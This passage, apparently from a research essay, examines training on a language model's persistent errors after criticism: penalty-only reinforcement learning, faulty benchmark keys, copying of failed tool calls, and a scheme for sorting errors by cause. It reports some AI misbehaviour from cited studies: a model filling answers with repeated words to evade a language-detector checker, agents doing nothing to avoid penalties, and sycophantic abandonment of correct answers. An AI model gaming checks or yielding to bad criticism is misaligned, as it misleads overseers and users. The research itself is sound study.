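| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone did almost as well as GRPO on the first attempt. It also preserved the variety of the model's answers, which training on right answers reduced. With 256 attempts, the model trained only on right answers solved fewer MATH problems than it had before training. (The AIME differences in the last column amount to a few problems out of 30.)

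To get these results, Zhu and colleagues had to switch off the step that compares each reward with the average, because it would have turned every −1 into zero. A developer who wants to use an all-wrong group can do the same and penalize the answers.

A penalty moves probability mostly to the alternatives that the model already favoured. Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score, which it converts into a probability. If it writes a token that had probability p, the penalty lowers that token's score in proportion to p(1 − p) and raises the score of every other token in proportion to p · q, where q is that other token's probability.

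In the first attempt at 47 × 86, suppose that after "47 × 6 =" the model gives the wrong number 272 a probability of 0.6, another wrong number, 262, a probability of 0.25, and the right number, 282, a probability of 0.1. Penalizing 272 lowers its score by 0.24 units. At first this helps 262 more than 282, raising their scores by 0.15 and 0.06. If the model then writes 262, a second penalty lowers that score too, and 282 can eventually become the most likely answer. If 282 had started with a probability of 0.001, the first penalty would have raised its score by only 0.0006.

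This process probably works poorly on persistent errors. The model failed to reach the right answer even after criticism gave it a reason to abandon its first one, which suggests that its other candidates are weak too. In *Feedback Friction*, errors persisted most where the model kept giving the same answer. If a wrong token has a probability of 0.99, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, and the penalty hardly lowers that probability. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it protects well-established knowledge such as grammar, but it also protects well-established mistakes.

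Their experiment doesn't settle how useful persistent errors are for training, because the wrong answers came from all kinds of questions, including ones the model usually solved. It also used only Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning. After hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, performance declined noticeably. Including right answers at a tenth of the usual weight prevented this, but that can't be done for a question the model never solves.

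A penalty on a whole answer also falls on its sound steps. *EP-GRPO* reports a test on 500 MATH problems in which another model graded each step, blind to whether the final answer was right. In the wrong answers, 51.5% of the steps were graded correct. The share may be higher after good criticism, as in the second attempt at 47 × 86, where only the final addition is wrong. But according to a summary in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that near misses give a much stronger training signal than random wrong answers. A near miss like the 47 × 86 attempt might therefore be worth using if the training can single out the faulty step.

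Training agents with penalties alone can fail completely. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalized agents for forbidden actions, such as running destructive commands. Without a reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run, since the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing. The mathematics result is consistent with this because a blank answer there counts as wrong and gets the same −1 as any other failure. But if "I don't know" weren't penalized, the model's answer rate could collapse, as it sometimes did in abstention training.

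### When the answer key is wrong

The argument for discarding these cases has so far been about cost, and its strength depends on how much a developer could learn from the failures by other means. A second argument applies even if training is free. A case is useful only if the model was actually wrong, and on some benchmarks most apparent failures come from faulty questions or answer keys.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined 15 older benchmarks on which models already did well. They gave the questions to several leading models and read every question that any model got wrong. They removed badly written questions and corrected the answer key where only the key was wrong. On 14 of the benchmarks, they could compare the number of errors before and after these changes. On 8 of those, more than half of the models' errors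 disappeared.

Faults in the benchmark accounted for 82% of errors on HotpotQA, 77% on SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) and 48% on GSM8K, but only 5% on high-school mathematics from MMLU. One SVAMP question states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key lists 2.

Of the roughly 3,060 questions in the 14 benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 as badly written and corrected the key for only 26. One GSM8K problem, for example, mentions ten stalls at first and twenty halfway through. If a model defends its own reading of a question like that, there is no correct solution to teach it and no reason to make it less confident on sound questions, so the case should be deleted.

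Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for faulty keys without reading the questions first. They used a method from exam design that estimates the ability of each test-taker and how the chance of matching the key changes with ability. On a sound question, stronger models should match the key more often. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to the answers that 114 models gave to each question and computed

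Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

Here d is the chance that an extremely strong model would match the key, and ℓ measures how well the curve fits the answers. The method flags a question when Δℓ is positive, which suggests that stronger models match the key less often.

It flagged 874 questions in seven benchmarks. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of those that weren't subjective were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 made these judgements after considering other strong models' assessments, so it may share their mistakes.

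Most of the flagged questions, however, ask which of several responses is better, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Only 32 of the 874 came from the benchmarks with factual answers. Among the 6,211 questions adapted from GSM8K and MATH, the method flagged 26, or 0.4%. The 81% figure therefore shows that the method is good at finding bad labels, but it is not an estimate of how many wrong answers a mathematics dataset's key contains.

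### How criticism concentrates the faulty keys

Even a small share of wrong answer keys can make up most of the cases where a model appears to stay wrong after criticism. Suppose a developer has 10,000 questions, 2% of them with wrong answer keys, and a model that gives the true answer 95% of the time. The model stays wrong after criticism in 20% of the cases where it made a mistake, and it defends its answer in 80% of the cases where it was right and the criticism is mistaken.

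On the 9,800 questions with correct answer keys, the model makes 490 mistakes and stays wrong on 98 of them after criticism. On the 200 questions with wrong keys, it gives the true answer to 190 and keeps 152 of those answers after criticism. The pipeline therefore records 98 + 152 = 250 persistent errors, but 61% of them are true answers that the key marks wrong.

Criticism worsens the mixture of real mistakes and correct answers marked wrong. Before the criticism, wrong answer keys accounted for 190 of the 680 answers marked wrong, or 28%. The model then corrected most of its real mistakes but kept most of its correct answers, so correct answers made up a larger share of those still marked wrong. This effect occurs when a model responds well to criticism.

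The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. The last row uses approximate rates for the chemistry model described earlier, which received the same objection whether it was right or wrong.

| Wrong keys | Model's accuracy | Real errors that persist | True answers defended | Share of apparent persistent errors due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 20% | 80% | 61% |
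| 0.4% | 95% | 20% | 80% | 23% |
| 2% | 70% | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| 2% | 99% | 20% | 80% | 89% |
| 2% | 95% | 94% | 73% | 23% |

Cases with faulty keys can make up nearly the whole collection if a model rarely makes mistakes, but they are a minor problem if it still makes many. The chemistry model's share is below the 28% it started from because it kept its wrong answers more often than its right ones when criticized. The calculation also assumes that the model is as accurate on questions with faulty keys as on the rest, which may overestimate its accuracy on them if writers tend to make mistakes on difficult questions.

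The 152 false cases would teach the model something wrong whichever lesson is intended. If it is trained on the supposedly correct solutions, it learns the wrong answers in the key. If it is trained to lower its confidence or to abstain, it learns to do so when its answers are true. If it is trained to recognize its limits, it learns that it can't do tasks it has just done. Because the false cases outnumber the 98 sound ones, deleting all 250 looks sensible if nobody is going to check them.

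Ordinary reinforcement learning is less vulnerable. If a model always gives the true answer and the key always rejects it, every answer in the group is marked wrong and the group has no effect on training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an extreme test in which the checker rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. Training slowed but didn't collapse. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while another filled its answers with repeated words until the language detector no longer recognized them as English.

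A wrong answer key does more harm when it matches a mistake the model tends to make. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced the training answers with the model's own errors. The model learned these more easily than the correct answers, its outputs became less varied, and its accuracy suffered. Deleting apparent persistent errors doesn't prevent this, because the pipeline marks an answer that matches the wrong key as right, and no critic objects to it.

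### Auditing the keys and then using the cases

The obvious reply is that a developer should check the answer keys and then train on the cases where the model was in fact wrong. In the example, reading the 250 cases at 15 minutes each would take a person about 63 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000 questions. That is a modest amount of work for a large training project, though questions in medicine or physics need specialists, whose time costs more.

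Such an audit would find 152 of the 200 wrong keys. For 38 of the other 48, the model first gave the correct answer, then abandoned it after the mistaken criticism. If it switched to the key's answer, the pipeline would record a successful correction and might train on it. To find these cases, the developer would have to check every first answer that didn't match the key, which means about 680 cases and 170 hours. That could still miss some of the remaining ten, where the model's own answer was also wrong and may have matched the wrong key. Vendrow and colleagues call their count of faulty questions a lower bound for a similar reason, since they didn't read questions on which every model's answer matched the key.

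Software that flags likely label errors can reduce the number of items people have to check. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten test sets, most of them images and text. For the image collection ImageNet, their software flagged 5,440 of 50,000 pictures. Five people looked at each flagged picture, and they confirmed 2,916 errors. Across all ten sets, about half of the flags were real errors, so deleting every flagged item would have removed roughly one correctly labeled item for each mislabeled one.

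The method of Land and Bikel is more precise, but it needs answers from many models. Of the 100 questions it ranked most suspicious, 97% were mislabelled when it used 57 models and 71% when it used seven. Sometimes the weaker models guess while the stronger ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern of answers as a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore treat their flags as a list for human review. Automatic deletion would remove the mistakes that strong models share, which are probably among the most useful things a developer could find in a collection of persistent errors.

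Human reviewers also make mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found "corrected" labels that were wrong even though all five reviewers had agreed on them. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their own labels with an earlier expert revision of MMLU and found one question where the expert had replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one.

Their audit also found real failures that the noise had hidden. One problem asks how many six-seat buses are needed for 67 classrooms of 66 students. The division gives exactly 737, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded up to 738. When Vendrow and colleagues wrote similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, the model made the same mistake about 20% of the time. This pattern is regular enough to train against, but a developer who attributed every remaining error on easy arithmetic to bad answer keys would have missed it.

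In the example, the audit leaves 98 real persistent errors, about one for every hundred questions. A developer might still decide that they aren't worth the computing time, but could no longer justify deleting them by saying that the answer key is wrong.

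## Whether the correct answer was out of the model's reach

After an audit has removed the wrong answer keys, the developer still has to find out why each remaining error persisted. The model may be unable to solve the problem at all. Or it may solve the problem fairly often in a new conversation, but have failed here because its first answer was still in the context or because the criticism left out something it needed.

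A correct answer is within reach if the model can produce it under some ordinary condition, such as a fresh attempt or a better criticism. If the answer was out of reach, the case is evidence for abstaining on such questions or for recording a limit. If the answer was within reach but something in the conversation prevented the model from reaching it, neither lesson fits. A model that learned from the failed 47 × 86 exchange to decline such questions might decline questions it usually gets right. The correct solution is worth teaching either way, but it is much easier to obtain when the model can write it.

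### Copying a failed answer

When an agent calls a tool and gets an error, its next prompt normally includes both the failed call and the error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether including them makes the agent less likely to repeat the call. Gumaan tested six small models on simulated office tools, and three of the six on repairing short programs. The failed calls were made by altering correct ones, for example by dropping a required argument, so every model faced the same mistakes.

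The measure is called corrective gain:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o).

Here a is the failed call, C is the text before it, o is the error message, and π is the model's probability of writing a. A positive G means the record made the failed call less likely, as its designers intend. G was negative for all six models. On the office tasks, the record multiplied the probability of each token of the failed call by about 2.8 on average. Among four candidate calls, the chance of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

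To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, which acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. This splits the effect in two:

- copying = log π(a | C, a, neutral message) − log π(a | C)
- meaning = log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, neutral message)

The copying and meaning terms add up to −G. Suppose the failed call has a probability of 0.02 at first, 0.30 after the neutral message and 0.36 after the error message. The copying term is then ln(0.30/0.02) = 2.71, and the meaning term is ln(0.36/0.30) = 0.18. In the office tests, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message itself had little effect, making repetition slightly more likely on office tasks and slightly less likely in program repair.

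Gumaan tried deleting the failed call and starting again with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks, and it gave the worst result of any arrangement. After a clean restart, 80% of the model's failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failure, compared with 31% when the usual record of the failed call stayed in context. The model always chose the most probable next token, so restoring the text that had led to a mistake produced the same mistake again. With random sampling, a restart can produce a different call, so this result doesn't count against fresh attempts in general.

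The largest of the six models had 1.7 billion parameters. Larger models in the same family copied less, and a line fitted to all six would reach zero copying at about 38 billion parameters. But leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan rejects the 38 billion figure as a prediction.

A follow-up suggests that the first study overstates the problem for persistent errors. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, ran similar tests on eight small models playing Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. The effect of the record depended on how likely the model already was to make the failed move. The table shows how often the failed move was the model's most probable reply.

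| Chance of the move before the attempt | Before any record | With the failed move and message in view | With a description that omits the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Over 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

The second row is closer to a persistent error, which begins with a mistake the model made itself. In that row, the record did reduce repetition, and it worked better than a description that left the move out. But the model would still have repeated 38% of the moves it had just seen fail. Most of the altered calls in the first study were calls the models would not have written unprompted, as in the first row. Gumaan has not repeated the analysis for tool calls.

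### The model's own answer in view

A visible answer can affect the next one in ways other than copying. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B for the latitude of various cities, with two options per question. A second prompt then invited it to change its answer. This prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from another model, which agreed, disagreed or was blanked out, and gave that model's accuracy as somewhere between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy.

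Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With no advice and its first answer visible, it never changed its answer.

Whether the answer was labeled as Gemma's own mattered more than whether it was visible. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying its earlier answer, using a task where it picked the even number out of two. It changed a wrong answer planted as its own 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer. So it was rereading the question, at least when the question was very easy.

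The same model gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. Kumaran and colleagues found that when the model's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and the model would switch answers. Agreeing advice moved its confidence only about 10% too far.

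Hiding the first answer therefore makes a model more willing to change its answer, but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers designed the questions so that about 75% of first answers would be right. At that accuracy, if the model switches on 85 of 100 questions when given opposing advice, at least 60 of those switches abandon a right answer.

GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it, but all these models are old. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested a related effect with moral dilemmas, presenting the same judgement either as the model's own or as someone else's. The label "your" had a large effect on older models and a much smaller one on five newer models. Current models may still be biased in the same direction, but the percentages from 2025 probably don't apply to them.

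### Errors that need no conversation

Some wrong answers come back even when the model has no earlier answer to copy or defend. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions.

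As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, did not. On some questions they became slightly more common. They therefore make up a growing share of larger models' errors. The samples weren't part of a conversation, so the model can't have repeated a wrong answer because it saw its first one.

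But fifteen matching samples don't prove that the right answer is out of reach. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the most probable answers. Suppose a model choosing between two one-word answers would give the right one 10% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, that falls to about 1.2%, and all 15 samples would be wrong 83% of the time.

When a model reasons at length, its remaining mistakes are more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to a problem would match. With reasoning on, the models made far fewer errors, but this chance was higher in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

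These results make the stuck cases in *Feedback Friction* harder to interpret. The models there kept giving the same wrong answer with the feedback already in the prompt, so the cause could have been something in the conversation or a wrong belief that the model would have expressed anyway. Separating the two requires asking the question again without the earlier conversation.

### A way to sort the cases

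The literature doesn't seem to contain a procedure for sorting persistent errors by cause, but these experiments suggest one. The developer changes one feature of the case at a time, starting with the easiest change to make, and stops when the model succeeds.

A model that stays wrong after criticism has had only one second attempt, which may have been unlucky. To get a baseline, the developer first reruns the revision 16 times in the original conversation with ordinary random sampling. At least four right answers could count as success. A model that solves the problem 3% of the time reaches four in about one of every 1,000 sets of 16, while a model that solves it half the time falls short in about 1% of sets. If the model solves the problem a quarter of the time, it could pass or fail. On questions with four options, pure guessing yields at least four right answers about 60% of the time,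 so the threshold has to be higher for those questions.

One test is to have the model answer the question 16 times in new conversations that leave out its first answer and the criticism. If it succeeds there but fails in reruns of the original conversation, something in that conversation got in the way. It could be the visible first answer, the wording of the criticism or the length of the text, and this test doesn't show which. If the new attempts fail, the model may still be able to reach the answer with help.

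The developer can hide the model's first answer by replacing it with a placeholder, while keeping the criticism. The criticism may need editing too, because a remark such as "47 × 6 is not 272" repeats the mistake. Gumaan found that quoting a failed call in the error message made small models more likely to write it again. If the model now succeeds, it could use the criticism once its own answer was hidden. But on a question with few options, it may just have become more willing to switch, as Gemma did. To check this, the developer can run the same test on questions where the first answer was right and the criticism was wrong. Failure is hard to interpret, since some criticism makes little sense without the answer it refers to.

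One way to test whether the answer was within reach is to have another model write a new criticism from the same material, with the same filter to hide the final answer. A model from a different family is a sensible choice because it may not share the same errors. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% also led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same errors consistently. If the model succeeds with the new criticism, that suggests the original, though valid, lacked something the model needed. It doesn't show that the model could have succeeded alone, because a detailed critique may supply most of the solution, as GPT-4o's did for many of the previously failed questions that were solved in the Critique-GRPO study.

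The prompt should describe the source of the criticism the same way as before, because that description alone can change the result. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average when the prompt attributed a counterargument to the model's own earlier session than when it gave no source.

The developer can show the model the first step of a correct solution, then the first two, and so on, and record how many steps it needs to reach the answer. If the first step is enough, the model can do most of the work but didn't find that step on its own. If it needs everything except the last line, its success is very weak evidence that the answer was within reach. If it fails even with most of the solution, that is the best evidence this procedure can provide that the answer was out of reach, although an error in the answer key that the audit missed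 would produce the same result.

### One thousand invented cases

Suppose a developer applies this to 1,000 persistent errors. The table uses invented counts to show how the sorting works.

| Where the model succeeds | Cases (invented) | Lesson the group supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts and reruns | 150 | No special lesson, since the second failure was probably bad luck |
| Fresh attempts but not reruns | 250 | How to recover with a failed exchange in view |
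| Reruns but not fresh attempts | 50 | The correct solution, taken from a successful rerun |
| Only after hiding the first answer | 80 | The correct solution, and how to recover with the first answer in view |
| Only after changing the critic | 170 | The correct solution, taken from the new revision |
| Only with part of the solution | 180 | The correct solution in stages, with low confidence or abstention in the meantime |
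| Nowhere | 120 | Abstention or a recorded limit |

If the developer labelled all 1,000 questions "I don't know", 400 of them would be questions the model had answered correctly in at least a quarter of its fresh attempts. Deleting all 1,000 would discard 700 questions that the model had answered correctly without seeing any of the worked solution. Many of those answers could serve as training targets.

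A model should sometimes decline a question even when the correct answer is within its reach. If it solves a question in 5 of 16 fresh attempts, the best estimate of its unaided chance is about 31%, so it would earn more by abstaining under the +1, 0, −1 scheme. It should abstain because of this low success rate, not because it stayed wrong after criticism. The success rate is also a natural target for the model's confidence when it answers without help. Once training raises the rate above 50%, the model should begin to answer.

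Cases are grouped by the first change that was enough, though other changes might also have worked. For example, the model might also have answered a question in the second group correctly with a new critic. The procedure also takes a fair amount of computation. With 16 answers per test, these 1,000 cases need 53,120 answers, not counting new criticisms or repeated tests with longer parts of the solution. A developer could sort a random sample of the cases first and decide from the proportions whether the rest are worth sorting.

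Real proportions could be very different. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, Llama-3.3 never corrected its answers to some MMLU Pro questions. About three-quarters of these were questions it got right at most 10% of the time without feedback. Fresh attempts at those questions would rarely have passed the test above, so the conversation was probably not the main obstacle for most of them.

### Training models to use a correction

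When the conversation was the obstacle, a developer can train the model to answer as well as it would have in a new conversation. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define contextual inertia as a model's tendency to keep following its earlier reasoning after the user has given new information. They examined failed conversations about problems that the models solved more than 70% of the time when all the information came in one message. GPT-4o, acting as judge, traced roughly 70% to 90% of the failures to the models' earlier replies.

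Their method, RLSTA, starts with a filter much like the fresh-attempt test. It keeps a conversation only if the model does better when it gets the full, correct question in a single message. Reinforcement learning then trains the last reply in the conversation with the reward

R = R_v + R_s / G.

R_v is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, and G is the number of replies in the group. R_s measures how probable the reply is under the starting model, averaged over the reply's tokens, given the full question in one message. If every reply in a group is wrong, R_v is always 0 but R_s still varies, so the group has some effect on the weights, unlike under plain GRPO. R_s can also favour a wrong reply that the model would typically give when starting fresh, which is why the filter matters.

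The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved when the user first stated some facts wrongly and then corrected them.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on right answers | GRPO | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 69.4 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.4 | 80.9 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5 | 51.9 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

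Ordinary GRPO achieved most of the improvement here. The extra reward added little, though it helped more when users revealed the facts one at a time. Fine-tuning on correct answers made three of the four models worse at handling corrections, so training on failed conversations with correct solutions added at the end may do the same. The evidence is indirect, because these users were correcting their own question and not the model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues also note that the method can't take a model beyond what it can do with the full question in one message, so it can't help with the last group in the sorting table.

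Some ordinary training may already reduce the copying of failed answers. In the games study, Gumaan tested OLMo 2, a model with about 1 billion parameters, using the versions its developers published from each stage of training. Even before any instruction training, the model became more likely to repeat a failed move after seeing the record. Most of this effect disappeared at the stage using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. We can't tell from one small model whether the method or the data was responsible.

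Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, use DPO directly for this purpose. At each step of a task, the agent proposes one action based on its full history and another based on only the recent part. Training then favours the action from the shorter history, so nobody has to judge which action was better. They also tried periodically clearing most of the history, without any training. The scores below are averages over eight kinds of task.

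| Model | Recent history only | Periodic clearing | Periodic clearing and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 68.9 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.0 | 71.1 | – |

Clearing the history helped here, whereas a clean restart had failed in Gumaan's test of tool calls. The agents sampled their actions at a temperature of 0.8, so they could act differently once the earlier text was gone. They also kept the latest exchange. The training added 3.6 points for Qwen3-8B but almost nothing for Llama-3.1-8B.

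Clearing a conversation also discards whatever was right in it. In the 47 × 86 example, 3,760 is correct and only 272 is wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces Loci, a method that removes errors selectively, and tests it on a guessing game in which the model narrows down a hidden target by asking questions. After a wrong guess, Loci estimates which of the model's earlier interpretations ruled out the true target, then has the user check that interpretation or deletes it. Recovery took 8.1 further exchanges on average, compared with 41.8 after a full restart.

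Llama-3.1-8B, which played the guessing game, was poor at locating its own errors. When both methods checked every suspected error with the user, recovery took 41% fewer exchanges with Loci's estimates than with the model's own. But Loci needs a list of all the possible targets, which most mathematics problems don't have.

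## Whether learning to accept criticism makes a model accept bad criticism

A model trained to stop repeating answers that a critic has correctly rejected can learn to give way without learning to judge whether the criticism is correct. If a user writes "I don't think that's right" about a correct answer, the model may replace it with a wrong one. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

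A systematic study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues in 2023 traced it partly to training on human feedback, according to *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the Ma and colleagues who developed DCPO). In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints, from base models, which have had only the first stage of training, to finished assistants. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every checkpoint with later training showed this behaviour. When the objection named another answer, most of these later checkpoints gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A developer who trains an assistant on persistent errors therefore probably starts with a model that already gives way too easily in some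 conversations.

### Four cases

A first answer can be right or wrong, and the criticism of it can be valid or invalid. The table shows all four combinations for 47 × 86, which equals 4,042. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. One model always follows the criticism and makes no mistakes in doing so, and the other always keeps its first answer.

| First answer | Criticism | Always follow | Always keep |
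|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (4,032) | Valid: "47 × 6 is 282, not 272" | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong (4,032) | Invalid: "47 × 80 is 3,670, not 3,760" | 0 | 0 |
| Right (4,042) | Valid: "You wrote 47 × 8 where you meant 47 × 80" | 1 | 1 |
| Right (4,042) | Invalid: "47 × 6 is 272, not 282" | 0 | 1 |

Criticism that calls a right answer wrong is never valid, so the third row uses a criticism of the working only.

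Persistent errors all belong in the first row, where a model that always follows criticism earns the full reward without examining any of it. The problem is that the other cases are missing, as they were when confidence was trained on failures alone. If the developer adds an equal number of cases from the fourth row, always following criticism and always rejecting it both average 0.5, and the model can do better only by telling the two kinds of case apart. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, make the same argument for their training method, which challenges right answers as readily as wrong ones.

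The lesson "give way sooner" doesn't apply to every persistent error. In the original 47 × 86 example, the model had already followed the critic's advice and made a new mistake, so rewarding it for changing its answer would have rewarded that mistake.

The cost of giving way depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for a user who challenges every answer. If a is the model's first-answer accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects after a challenge, and k the share of right answers it abandons, then accuracy changes by

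(1 − a)c − ak.

Challenges raise a model's accuracy only if a, the share of its initial answers that are right, is below c/(c + k), where c is the chance that it corrects a wrong answer when challenged and k is the chance that it abandons a right one. Suppose training raises c from 0.4 to 0.6 but also raises k from 0.1 to 0.2. If the model is initially right half the time, challenges now raise its accuracy by 20 points instead of 15. If it is right 90% of the time, they now lower its accuracy by 12 points instead of 5. The same training therefore does more harm as models improve, unless critics object mainly to wrong answers.

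### Training in one direction only

One way to test this is to train a model only to accept good arguments and then give it bad ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions. They branched each debate into alternative replies and scored each reply by how many right answers it contained or led to. They then trained copies of a model to prefer the better replies. One copy learned only from cases where it should accept a right answer, another only from cases where it should resist a wrong one, and a third from a balanced mixture.

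In a separate test, an adversary argued for false claims. The untrained Llama-3.1-70B adopted them 60.8% of the time on average. The rate rose to 85.8% after accept-only training, and fell to 15.1% after resist-only training and 22.7% after balanced training. In this experiment, learning only to accept good arguments made the model accept bad ones more often.

Ma and colleagues found a less consistent effect. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using examples in which a model corrects a wrong answer after reading evidence. The training improved the use of evidence in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 7 of those 13, the model also became more likely to abandon a right answer when a user merely suggested a wrong one. On mathematical word problems, the share of wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B corrected after seeing a reference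 note rose by 15.0 percentage points, but the share of right answers it abandoned under pressure also rose, by 11.7 points. On questions about obscure facts, the same kind of training reduced the share of right answers it abandoned by 26.4 points.

Training a model only to resist can be just as damaging. In Yang and Yeung's *Resist and Update* (2026), each question concerns a hidden fact with two possible values and includes clues with stated reliabilities, so the correct probability can be calculated exactly. A user then disagrees with the model, which counts as evidence if the user is reliable and as pressure if not. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B resisted pressure 28% of the time and updated on evidence 88% of the time. After fine-tuning on resistance alone, it resisted pressure 100% of the time, even when the wording was unfamiliar, but updated on evidence only 1% of the time. A model like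 this would keep almost all of its wrong answers even when a reliable user corrected it.

Older models showed a milder version of the same problem. In a test from *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a simulated user tentatively offered the right answer to questions that a model had got wrong. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% to 79.6% for models trained with SMART, the reinforcement learning method the paper proposes.

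### Indices of stubbornness and sycophancy

A model that keeps its answer may be stubborn or may know that it is right. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, separate the two by running each disagreement in both directions. They plant option x in the conversation as if the model had chosen it, and have the user argue for option y. Then they plant y and have the user argue for x. For each pair of options,

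- stubbornness = min[P(keeps x when y is argued), P(keeps y when x is argued)]
- sycophancy = min[P(moves from x to y), P(moves from y to x)]

The overall indices average these values over all pairs. Taking the minimum removes the effect of knowledge, because a model that is sure of x keeps it in one version and moves to it in the other, so it scores 0 on both indices. One problem asks for the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp. GPT-4.1 always moved from the crudest answer to the best one when the user argued for the best, and moved from the best to the crudest 30% of the time when the user argued for the crudest. Its sycophancy on that pair is the smaller of the two rates, 0.3.

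Another index uses the answer key. "Defer to truth" (DTT) is how often the model accepts a right answer that the user argues for, and "abandon truth" (AT) is how often it leaves a right answer planted as its own. They combine into

benefit = (DTT − AT + 1)/2.

A model that always follows the user has DTT = 1 and AT = 1, while a model that never changes its answer has 0 for both, and both models score 0.5. Persistent errors provide information only about DTT, so a model that always follows the user would look perfect if judged on them alone.

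The table shows results for a problem about the path of a ball after its string breaks. The last two columns give the percentage of right answers when the model answered alone and after the staged disagreements.

| Model | Stubbornness | Sycophancy | Benefit | Right alone | Right after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.76 | 0 | 0.54 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
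| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.05 or less | 0.06 | 0.96 | 77.5 | 79.5 |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning would do well on a simple sycophancy test, although it accepted a right answer from the user only 15% of the time. Dunlap and colleagues used just two physics problems, so the numbers illustrate how the indices work but aren't enough to rank the models. The disagreements were also about planted answers, which a model may treat differently from answers it produced itself.

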